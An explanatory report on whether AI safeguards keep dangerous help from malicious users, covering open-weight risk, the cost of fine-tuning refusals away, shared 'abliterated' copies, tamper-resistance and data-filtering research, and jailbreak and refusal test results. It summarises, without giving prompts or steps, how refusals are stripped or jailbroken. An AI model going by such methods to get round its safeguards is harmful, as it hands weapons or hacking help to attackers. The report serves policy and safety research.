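# Open weights, jailbreaks and fine-tuning: do AI safeguards keep dangerous help away from malicious users?

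## The argument that dangerous users are few, and what it assumes about safeguards

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. Governments and AI companies worry most about misuse that could hurt very many people at once, above all getting help with biological or chemical weapons or with attacks on computer systems. To prevent this, companies use safeguards. They train models to decline dangerous requests, monitor how customers use them, and restrict who can reach their riskier abilities.

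The safeguards leak. Some users find ways to word a request so that a model answers anyway. Others retrain a model on a small set of examples until it stops declining. And anyone can download a large number of capable models outright, after which the company that made them has little say in what happens next. Whether any of this ends in disaster depends a good deal on how many people would use the help for something terrible, and there is a reassuring argument that hardly anyone would. In premises, it runs:

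1. Very few people want to cause mass harm.
2. Few of those people have the skill to do it.
3. A capable AI model could supply the skill they lack.
4. Safeguards stop that help from reaching them.

The argument concludes that the actor pool, the people or groups who intend serious harm and can carry it out alone or with help they can get, stays small. This conclusion depends on the argument's claim about safeguards more than it may seem to. Without that claim, the premise that AI could supply the missing skill becomes a reason for alarm.

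### Scarce intent and scarce skill

Most people with dangerous skills never use them to hurt anyone. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. David Manheim, a risk researcher interviewed for that article, said the reason is that "most people don't want to do terrorism." Even among terrorists, few want to wipe out humankind, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*.

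Even if dangerous users are few, some exist. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilization even at great harm to themselves. He asked readers to imagine a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Cities there would be destroyed even though people's motives were the same as in our world. Bostrom argues that we avoided this by luck, because nuclear weapons happened to be hard to make.

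Safeguards are meant to keep the skill to cause harm scarce, since they don't change how many people want to cause it. It is surprisingly hard to estimate how scarce that skill is. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on two specialists' estimates of how many Americans have the expertise and facilities to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of the research organisation RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and perhaps one and a half to three times as many with the private sector included. Michael Montague, a biologist, estimated 40 to 70. Their estimates differ by roughly a hundredfold or more, mainly because they disagreed about how difficult one laboratory step is and whether a long covert project would escape notice.

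If few people want to cause mass harm and few are able to, very few will have both traits, provided the two are unrelated. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one person in a million has the motive and one in ten thousand has the ability. A country of 300 million would then hold 300 people with the motive and, on average, 0.03 people with both. The true overlap may be even smaller. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that motive and ability may be negatively correlated, because someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a lot to lose. He names exceptions, including the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

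Amodei worries that AI would break the correlation by raising a "disturbed loner" to the level of a trained virologist. In the made-up country above, that would increase the number of dangerous people from 0.03 towards 300 without changing anybody's motives.

The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier made a similar argument about biotechnology: people with such motives are "mercifully rare", but the more people have access to a technique, the likelier it is that one of them means harm. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, replied that this shows at most that some groups have the motive, and that an argument is still needed that the technology will give them the means. It is fair to ask for the same argument about AI. It would have to show uplift, which is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of success over what they could do with other available resources. A model that only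 repeats what is already in a library gives no uplift, even if the information is alarming. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 pointed to substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success".

Whether someone intends an attack can also depend on how much skill it requires. The blogger jefftk, in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, expects more kinds of actor to try an attack as it takes less knowledge, talent and motivation. Someone whose grudge would not sustain five years of study might still follow instructions for five weeks. A counterargument, which Amodei calls the best objection to his own view, is that most disturbed individuals lack the patience for a months-long project, even with a machine guiding them, and may prefer other weapons anyway. He regards this as flimsy protection, since the motive "only has to materialize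 once".

### Which safeguards survive which route

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through a service that its developer or a partner controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and change the model. Examples include Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes options between these extremes, such as closed models that customers can retrain through the developer's service. It lists several benefits of open weights: researchers can inspect the model, poorer institutions can build on it, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines.

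Developers rely on three kinds of safeguard. Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests. In usage monitoring, the provider uses filters, logs and account reviews to detect and stop harmful use. Access controls, such as identity checks or programmes for vetted users, limit who may use a model or its riskier abilities. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, sketch how these could work together at a hypothetical company. One filter screens each request and another screens the answer. An account that keeps sending suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in serious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to return under a new name.

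The layers exist because refusal training alone is weak. Amodei writes that "all models can be jailbroken", and gives this as the reason Anthropic added a separate filter for output related to biological weapons. The filter accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. No law requires companies to use one, and he fears that competitors will leave it out to save money.

Refusal training is stored in the model's weights, while monitoring and access controls belong to the service that provides access to it. This difference matters because the three ways around the safeguards differ in who runs the model. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, without changing the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small set of examples, and some providers sell it as a service. Downloading the weights gives the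 user a complete copy of the model.

| Route | Refusal training | Usage monitoring | Access controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a closed model | Defeated | Left standing: filters and account reviews can still catch the exchange | Left standing |
| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | Defeated | Left standing: the provider still runs the altered model and can check the training examples and later use | Left standing |
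| Downloaded weights | Defeated: the user can train refusals away or find a copy without them | Gone on the user's own hardware; possible where a hosting company runs the model | Gone once the weights are public |

A safeguard is "left standing" if the attacker still has to deal with it, even if it doesn't stop them. Some jailbreaks get past filters too, and a filter that nobody maintains gives little protection.

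The bottom row is different in kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that any user can trivially switch off the filters a developer ships with an open-weight model. The developer also can't take the model back. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, according to the same paper, had more than 3 million downloads a month. Some oversight is still possible when people rent the model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. These companies know which models they serve, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) observes, so developers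 could in principle arrange monitoring with them.

An open-weight model's remaining built-in protection is its tamper resistance, the effort needed to undo its safeguards by changing its weights. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the practical goal is to make the job onerous, though so far it has mostly taken little effort.

### A simple model of the actor pool

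A small formula makes it easier to see where the disagreements lie:

pool = U + A(1 − s)

U is the number of people with harmful intent who can act unaided. A is the number of people with harmful intent who cannot act unaided but could with AI help. s is the share of A that safeguards stop, between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, U is 10 and A is 100. If safeguards stop 95% of the people in A, the pool is 10 + 100 × 0.05 = 15. If they stop only 20%, it is 10 + 100 × 0.8 = 90. The pool is six times as large in the second case, even though people's intentions and the technology are the same.

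That jump is large only because of the assumption that A is much bigger than U. If A is 5 instead, the same collapse in safeguards moves the pool from 10.25 to 14. Someone who thinks that AI gives amateurs little real help, or that would-be attackers give up for lack of patience, is in effect saying that A is small, and so should not worry much about s. Someone who shares Amodei's picture thinks that A is large and growing, so these two people could agree on every fact about jailbreaks and still disagree about how much jailbreaks matter.

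Other work has modelled both halves of the formula more carefully. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack using four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. They first estimated each factor without AI, then had experts and simulated experts estimate how AI would change it. The AI systems of the time raised the total estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Each factor contributed in at least one scenario, so a count of dangerous users like the one above leaves out much of what determines the risk. They advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and the invented numbers here deserve even less trust.

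The method of Clymer and colleagues comes closest to estimating s. In it, a developer estimates how many hours a novice would need to cause large-scale harm without the model, and how many hours novices are willing to spend. The developer then pays a team to attack the safeguards, records how long each harmful answer takes to extract, and counts those hours towards the time a novice would need with the model. On this view, safeguards stop the people who are not willing to spend that time, so s depends partly on the attackers. The same filter might stop nearly all of the impulsive ones and few of those prepared to spend a year.

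### The least protected model sets the level

Attackers can choose among models, so the best-defended product on the market is a poor guide to s. If four companies each stop 95% of the people in A, and a fifth offers an equally capable model that stops 20%, then anyone who tries the fifth faces only its safeguards. The pool in the example is then close to 90, and one of the other four companies could raise its figure from 95% to 99% with almost no effect on the pool's size.

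So s depends on the least protected model that is capable enough. This is why some critics distrust any policy of keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls this approach, nonproliferation, "brittle" because it relies on a single chokepoint.

A model's capability matters as much as its lack of safeguards, because even an unprotected model does not enlarge the pool of dangerous users if it cannot supply the skill they are missing. At any given time, there may be some help that only the strongest closed models can give, and their safeguards are the ones that matter for it. How long this lasts depends on the capability lag, the time it takes open-weight models to reach the same level of ability as closed ones. Recent estimates range from a few months to about a year. Toner, in *Nonproliferation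 is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

In the formula, a new closed model with a new dangerous ability increases A while s is still high. When an open-weight model gains the same ability, s falls for that ability. The pool can stay small when the closed model is released and jump when the open-weight model catches up, even though no company has weakened its safeguards.

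### Who gets past the safeguards

A selection effect favours the optimists. Working out a jailbreak takes some ingenuity, and retraining a model takes some technical competence. People with these skills, along with patience and money, are more likely than average to be in U already, while people in A by definition cannot manage alone. Safeguards that an expert defeats in an afternoon might therefore still stop most of the people they need to stop, and researchers breaking a model does not by itself mean that s has fallen sharply. Clymer and colleagues account for this in their method. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they require the team attacking the safeguards to be more competent on average than such novices, so that the results err on the side of caution.

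Even so, the effect is limited, because skill with AI models is different from skill with pathogens. A decent programmer who knows no biology belongs in A and may find the retraining routine.

More seriously, the filter works only if each attacker has to get past the safeguards personally. People remove the refusals from open-weight models and share the stripped copies under the labels "abliterated" or "uncensored". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of them on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. They circulate as freely as the originals and on the same sites, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 study by the Combating Terrorism Center. One competent person can therefore spend an afternoon stripping a model that anyone without the skill can then use. Jailbreaks sold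 on the black market raise the same problem for closed models. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a hypothetical company therefore buys these jailbreaks once the price falls to what a novice might pay, and then patches the hole. Stripped models can't be fixed this way, because no provider controls the copies.

Some obstacles remain. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that when a hosting site takes a model down, casual users find it much harder to get. Copies stripped of their safeguards sometimes perform worse than the originals. The largest models also need more hardware than a person can keep at home. For example, Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Combating Terrorism Center study treats the hardware requirement as a logistics barrier that disappears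 once somebody runs a stripped copy as a paid service from a permissive country. These obstacles are why s in the example is 0.2 and not zero, but they are inconveniences that have little to do with how much a person knows about weapons.

Skilled attackers probably also benefit from AI. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors with AI than about novices, and Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern of AI helping low-level or high-level attackers more. If AI makes the 10 people in U more dangerous, the expected harm rises even though the pool doesn't grow.

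### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argued that a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights should ask how much risk the release would add to what is already possible with other models and tools, rather than how dangerous the model is. Most later discussion of this added risk, called marginal risk, comes from their framework, which has six steps. An analyst should name the threat and who would carry it out, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. When they checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps, six were incomplete. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk.

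Their answers differed by kind of harm. They judged the marginal risk low for automated detection of software flaws as of early 2024, because attackers already had tools for it and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models had made these easy for non-experts to create and no good defence was in sight.

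In the invented example, the marginal risk of releasing a model depends on which models are already available. If only well-protected closed models exist, the pool is 15. When a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, stripped copies appear, s falls to 0.2 and the pool grows to 90, so the marginal risk of that release is 75 people. If another developer then publishes a model of the same ability, the marginal risk is about zero, because anyone who wanted a stripped model already had one and A and s don't change. The second model may add a little risk if it is easier to run. If s fell to 0.18, for example, the pool would gain two people. If the second model were more capable and raised A from 100 to 150, the pool would grow to 10 + 150 × 0.8 = 130, a marginal risk of 40. Developers can check for such extra ability before release with a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which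 a company trains its own model for harmful ability to see what an attacker could get.

The second model's measured effect depends on the baseline. After its release, the pool is 75 larger than it was before any open release, but the same size as it was the day before. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including a comparison with offering the same model through a monitored service, and they warn against assuming that such a service is safe merely because it is closed. They also say that the framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, since it has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits.

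Bengio and colleagues also point out that small increases can add up. Suppose five open-weight releases in a row are each a little easier to strip of safeguards and run than the last, and each lowers s by 0.15. The pool grows from 15 to 30, then 45, 60, 75 and 90. Each developer can truthfully report that its model added 15 people to the pool, so if an increase of 15 is acceptable, all five releases pass.

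## Experiments on removing safeguards from downloadable models

How soon copies without refusals appear after a model's release depends on how difficult and expensive the refusals are to remove. Researchers have measured this since 2023. Removal was cheap then and still is for most models, although the largest ones now require substantial equipment and skill.

### What removal costs

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed a commercial model's safety behaviour by fine-tuning it on about ten harmful examples through the vendor's paid service, for less than $0.20. In his 2026 Combating Terrorism Center study for CTC Sentinel, Adam Hadley gives the cost as "a few dollars", but the difference is too small to matter. Also in 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 (parameters are the numbers that make up a model's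 weights). Using a single graphics card and less than $200, they cut the model's refusal rate to roughly 1%.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a closed model, so its vendor could still have checked the ten examples they used. Meta could not make such a check with Llama 2, because people could download the model's weights and fine-tune it themselves.

The number of examples needed to remove refusals has barely changed, although those models are long obsolete and developers have had three years to make refusals sturdier. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that fewer than 100 examples could reverse even techniques meant to make models resist harmful modification. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, describes removing safeguards with dozens of examples in a matter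 of minutes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still reported that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training. The Chinese company Z.AI co-wrote that framework and publishes open weights itself, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the problem. The framework adds that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets sometimes accidentally weakens refusals too.

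The main obstacle to removing safeguards is model size. Removal gets harder as models grow, according to CTC Sentinel, and the outcome is uncertain at the largest scale. Even so, people have removed safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and by July 2026 researchers had done it with Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Tse and colleagues expect the danger from the very largest models to come mostly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But only the first person to remove a model's safeguards faces that barrier in full, since others can use the modified copy.

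When Hadley wrote, nobody outside Moonshot knew whether the larger Kimi K3 would resist the same treatment. He knew of no major open-weight developer that had tried to remove its own model's refusals and published the results, though OpenAI had published a related study of gpt-oss. He thought a competent team could settle the question in a few weeks.

### Why refusals come off more easily than knowledge

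A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from a vast collection. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 explanation that such later training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay largely unchanged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, likewise describes safety training as a layer that suppresses behaviour without removing the underlying abilities. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards therefore has to undo only that layer.

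The small number of examples supports this account. If a model refuses chemistry questions before fine-tuning on ten examples and answers them well afterwards, it must already have learned the chemistry, because ten examples are far too few to teach it.

So a stripped model can do at most what the original could have done if it had answered. If the original gets virology wrong, the stripped copy will too. In the formula above, cheap removal lowers s but doesn't change A, which depends on the model's capability. The models of 2023 were weak, so the experiments on them were alarming mainly because of what they implied about later models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous capability between an intact model and a stripped one grows as models get larger. A few hundred dollars spent on removal buys more help each year, even if removal gets no cheaper.

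Fine-tuning on dangerous technical material can add knowledge that a model lacked, and developers try to measure how much through worst-case fine-tuning tests. Most models in circulation with their safeguards removed have undergone a simpler change that only stops them from refusing requests.

Stripping a model's safeguards often does some damage to the model. CTC Sentinel reports that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals and behave quite differently in other ways. An experiment by Aleksander Fafuła, cited by Hadley, found side effects on how models from several families make decisions. This damage may offer little protection. An attacker only needs a model that is good enough, and a strong new model that has lost some quality may still be better than an intact one from the year before. People who share stripped models can also try several versions and keep the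 best.

### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have responded by trying many ways to train a finished model so that hostile fine-tuning takes longer to undo its refusals. Some of these are forms of "unlearning", which aims to erase dangerous knowledge instead of just suppressing the answers. Researchers often measure the result in fine-tuning steps. Each step is one adjustment of the model's weights after it processes a batch of examples.

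Casper and colleagues found that dozens of fine-tuning steps consistently undo the leading safety training and unlearning methods. The most durable defence they knew of withstood several hundred steps when people other than its inventors attacked it. Inventors themselves often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. Any durability figure that comes only from the team that built the defence therefore deserves suspicion. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because a team tends to train its defence against a narrow set of attacks, and the defence may fail against others. Tse and colleagues also warn that common tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

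Another weakness of unlearning is that it appears to hide knowledge more than remove it. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the supposedly forgotten subject has broken some of the best methods, which is hard to explain if the knowledge was gone.

Defences that hold up for longer tend to make the model worse. Casper and colleagues describe major losses of general knowledge and fluency in models that withstand repeated attempts at retraining. A developer who used such a method would give an advantage to competitors who didn't. Ideally, a model's refusals would be so closely tied to its abilities that nobody could remove them without ruining the model. No open-weight developer has convincingly demonstrated such a model, according to Hadley in CTC Sentinel, and hardly anyone is funding a serious attempt.

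### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker can't uncover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. They trained some models on the full collection and others on a version from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

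Their filter worked in two stages. A keyword search passed more than 90% of documents without further checks. A small AI classifier then selected which of the rest to remove, so that an ordinary biology paper would not be dropped just for containing the word "pathogen". In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

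The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice biology test whose content is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The filtered models did far worse on it than the unfiltered one, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then attacked their own models by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this, and did more than ten times better than models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining.

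This is the strongest result for any defence of open weights, but three things limit it. One is that the figure of 10,000 steps comes from the team that built the defence, and similar figures for other methods shrank when outsiders tested them. Later work does support the result, however. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which undoing filtering took orders of magnitude more computing than undoing other safeguards.

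The models were also small. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need much more extensive filtering. A large model might learn things from a few dangerous documents that slip past the filter that a small model could not. It might also infer some of the missing material from harmless sources.

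If an attack costs very little, making it ten times as expensive can still leave it cheap. The 300 million tokens in the attack amount to about 0.05% of the text the models originally learned from. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, point out that thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the training text may be harder. A novice would not know what to collect, which is some protection, but one knowledgeable person could share a collection or the retrained model. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the need for data is a serious bottleneck.

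To make dangerous knowledge even harder to restore, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, both filtered the training data and suppressed a subject throughout pretraining, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous. Fine-tuning a one-billion-parameter model to match an unfiltered model's medical knowledge then took over 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. Stronger suppression somewhat reduced the model's performance on other material, though this trade-off improved across the model sizes they tried. One billion parameters is very small by current standards, and other teams have yet to report results from attacking the method.

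#### Where filtering works

Filtering training data seems to work much better against some harms than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing material on a whole scientific or engineering field can protect a model durably, but that filtering does not give durable protection against simple tendencies, such as writing toxic text, or for some niche scientific topics. This makes sense if a model can learn to write insults from almost any sample of ordinary language but needs specialist sources to learn advanced virology. The filtering method also matters, as OpenAI found one version ineffective in gpt-oss.

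Developers of AI models for biology, which work on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, also rely on filtering. The training data for one such model, Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The results from language models may not apply to biology models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Further training has already improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

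Hacking may be the hardest case for data filtering. The knowledge that helps a programmer find and fix a security flaw is close to the knowledge that helps an intruder exploit it, so removing it also hurts defenders. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) accepts that filtering such material is hard to get right but still prefers it, because safeguards that developers add after pretraining are so unreliable. The paper suggests that the developer of a closed model could offer a filtered version to the public and keep the full version for trusted users. A developer who publishes the full version's weights cannot restrict it to trusted users.

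#### Material from outside

When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models text containing the information filtered out of their training data, the models could use it to answer questions. Many AI systems now search the web and read what they find, so they may still be able to give someone information they didn't learn in training.

The researchers added a defence after pretraining that helped with this problem. But it failed when they combined retraining with outside material, as did every other defence they tested. A closed service could at least monitor what its model looks up and step in.

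Filtering may keep part of its benefit even when a model can search the web, because searching takes some skill. Human experts find better answers online than novices do because they know what to look for and can tell when a source is wrong. Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test on large ones. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would still give a novice less help than an unfiltered one. The size of that difference could determine whether filtering is worthwhile.

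### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot gave an unusually public example of filtering training material for a model near the frontier. While preparing to release the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, it noticed that the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced this to security content in its general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from being rewarded for success (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

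Moonshot then compared the model with a version trained without the cuts. The test asked each to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results together with scores for two other open-weight models:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
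| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points. Without them, it would have scored about 57 points higher than Kimi K3, so they removed roughly a sixth of the gain. The model, which anyone can download, still solves 81% of such tasks and is very good at hacking.

The effect may have been small partly because Moonshot started with a model that was already trained. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it began with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered the data before their models had learned anything. General coding practice may also teach much of what a hacker needs, in which case even a filter applied from the start would achieve less against hacking than it did in biology.

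The cuts look more useful when K3.1 Pro is compared with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which attackers could already download. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have outscored V4.1-Flash, but the released version scores lower. By the standard of marginal risk, a modest reduction kept the release from adding to the hacking ability already available in open-weight models, at least on this test. But that reasoning depends on what competitors have already published, and would permit a higher score as soon as one of them released a stronger model.

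The test is unpublished, so outsiders can't rerun the comparison. They can run their own tests on the released weights, but not on the version without the cuts. The scores are for the model as Moonshot trained it, so they don't show how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the missing 9.5 points.

The model's refusals do not reliably cover what the filtering left, either. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the model complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests but that its refusals were easy to bypass.

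### Who would strip a model, and whether it would help them

The people who run these experiments know how to train AI models and want to publish a result. Neither is true of most people who might want to hurt someone. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four groups: ordinary users who rely on what others have made, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to an AI developer's. An experiment can show that a task is within reach of one of these groups, but not how many of its members want to do it or whether those who do would think of using AI.

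Experts on terrorism disagree about this last point. In CTC Sentinel, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and that AI would make them more efficient without transforming what they do. Hadley, writing in the same journal, agrees with nearly all of this but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware is cheap and simple, and that no provider can see what its user is doing or withdraw access. His description fits a small model on a laptop better than a trillion-parameter one, so for now the stripped models that best suit terrorists' habits are also the less capable ones.

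These experiments do not measure whether an attack would succeed. *Deep Ignorance* tests whether a model can pick the right answer from four, but a person attempting an attack would also need materials, practical skill, time and secrecy. Refusal rates show even less, because they count only whether a model answers, so the rate of about 1% for Llama 2 would have been the same if every answer had been wrong.

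## Tests of refusals and defences in deployed models

Most people use AI through an app and never handle the model's weights, so their questions are subject to the safeguards that the developer or host has set up. Evaluators test these safeguards in two main ways. One is to ask for harmful help directly and count how often the model refuses, which indicates what someone can get without trying to evade the safeguards. The other is to have experts try to get past the safeguards and record how long it takes, which indicates how much effort is enough.

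### Asking directly

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online, released the first AI benchmark, or standard test, built specifically around terrorism. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) presents a pilot run on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each response answered a single question in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal.

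The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. About a third of all responses gave meaningful uplift, so roughly a quarter of the 43% that weren't full refusals contained little that a web search wouldn't have turned up.

To judge uplift, the testers used automated web searches to gather what a competent person could have found on each question in a similar amount of time, then graded how far the model's answer went beyond that. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, they also considered accuracy, because wrong answers don't help an attacker. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about such weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online, and nine gave accurate instructions that someone could have acted on. These results depend on the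 quality of the searches, since a poor search makes a model look more helpful than it is. The threshold for counting a model among the 15 was also low, since one such answer was enough.

Two of the 27 models had been stripped of their refusal training, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The average is poor even without them. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25, with their refusal training intact, fully refused only about 61% of the time.

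Refusals also varied with the topic and the user's stated purpose. Tech Against Terrorism found that models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. When the testers changed the stated purpose but not the technical content, models complied with 17% of requests for one purpose and 42% for another, though a model has no way to check such a claim.

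Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The organisation concluded that whether a model was open or closed did not determine how safe it was. That may well be true of refusals, although the comparison included only four closed models. But testing one answer at a time can't trigger safeguards that rely on detecting patterns, such as account reviews, and those are the safeguards that a downloaded model lacks.

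Tech Against Terrorism funded the pilot itself and tested only 26 of the 152 types of misuse in its catalogue (151 according to its press release). Each model gave about three or four responses per type, too few to say much about any one model on any one topic. The organisation treats its figures as a lower bound because real users ask again when a model refuses. This is reasonable for the 26 types it tested, but models might do better or worse on the rest.

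In March 2026 the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and the broadcaster CNN opened accounts as 13-year-olds and asked ten popular consumer chatbots for help planning violent attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that, across more than 700 responses, eight of the ten gave help, and two of those did so almost every time.

### How long experts need

For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), government testers posed as attackers and looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. They found one in every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

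The effort needed to bypass safeguards varied widely. In one test on biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to bypass a leading model's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. Another leading model, released six months later, took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

The 40-fold improvement in half a year comes from comparing two models on a topic that companies defend unusually hard, so it does not show that AI safeguards in general improved that much. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives figures from the institute's work that show patchy progress. Getting past safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Some recent models were still vulnerable to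 basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. Even within a well-defended topic, some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition, and found almost no relationship (an R² of 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). The institute's explanation is that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into defences. If that's right, s in the formula for the actor pool won't rise just because models become more capable.

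In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI compared companies by how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for their models. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers built software that generates attacks automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four closed models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons. The spending estimates assume that the attacker has the same software.

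| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for every field tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 |
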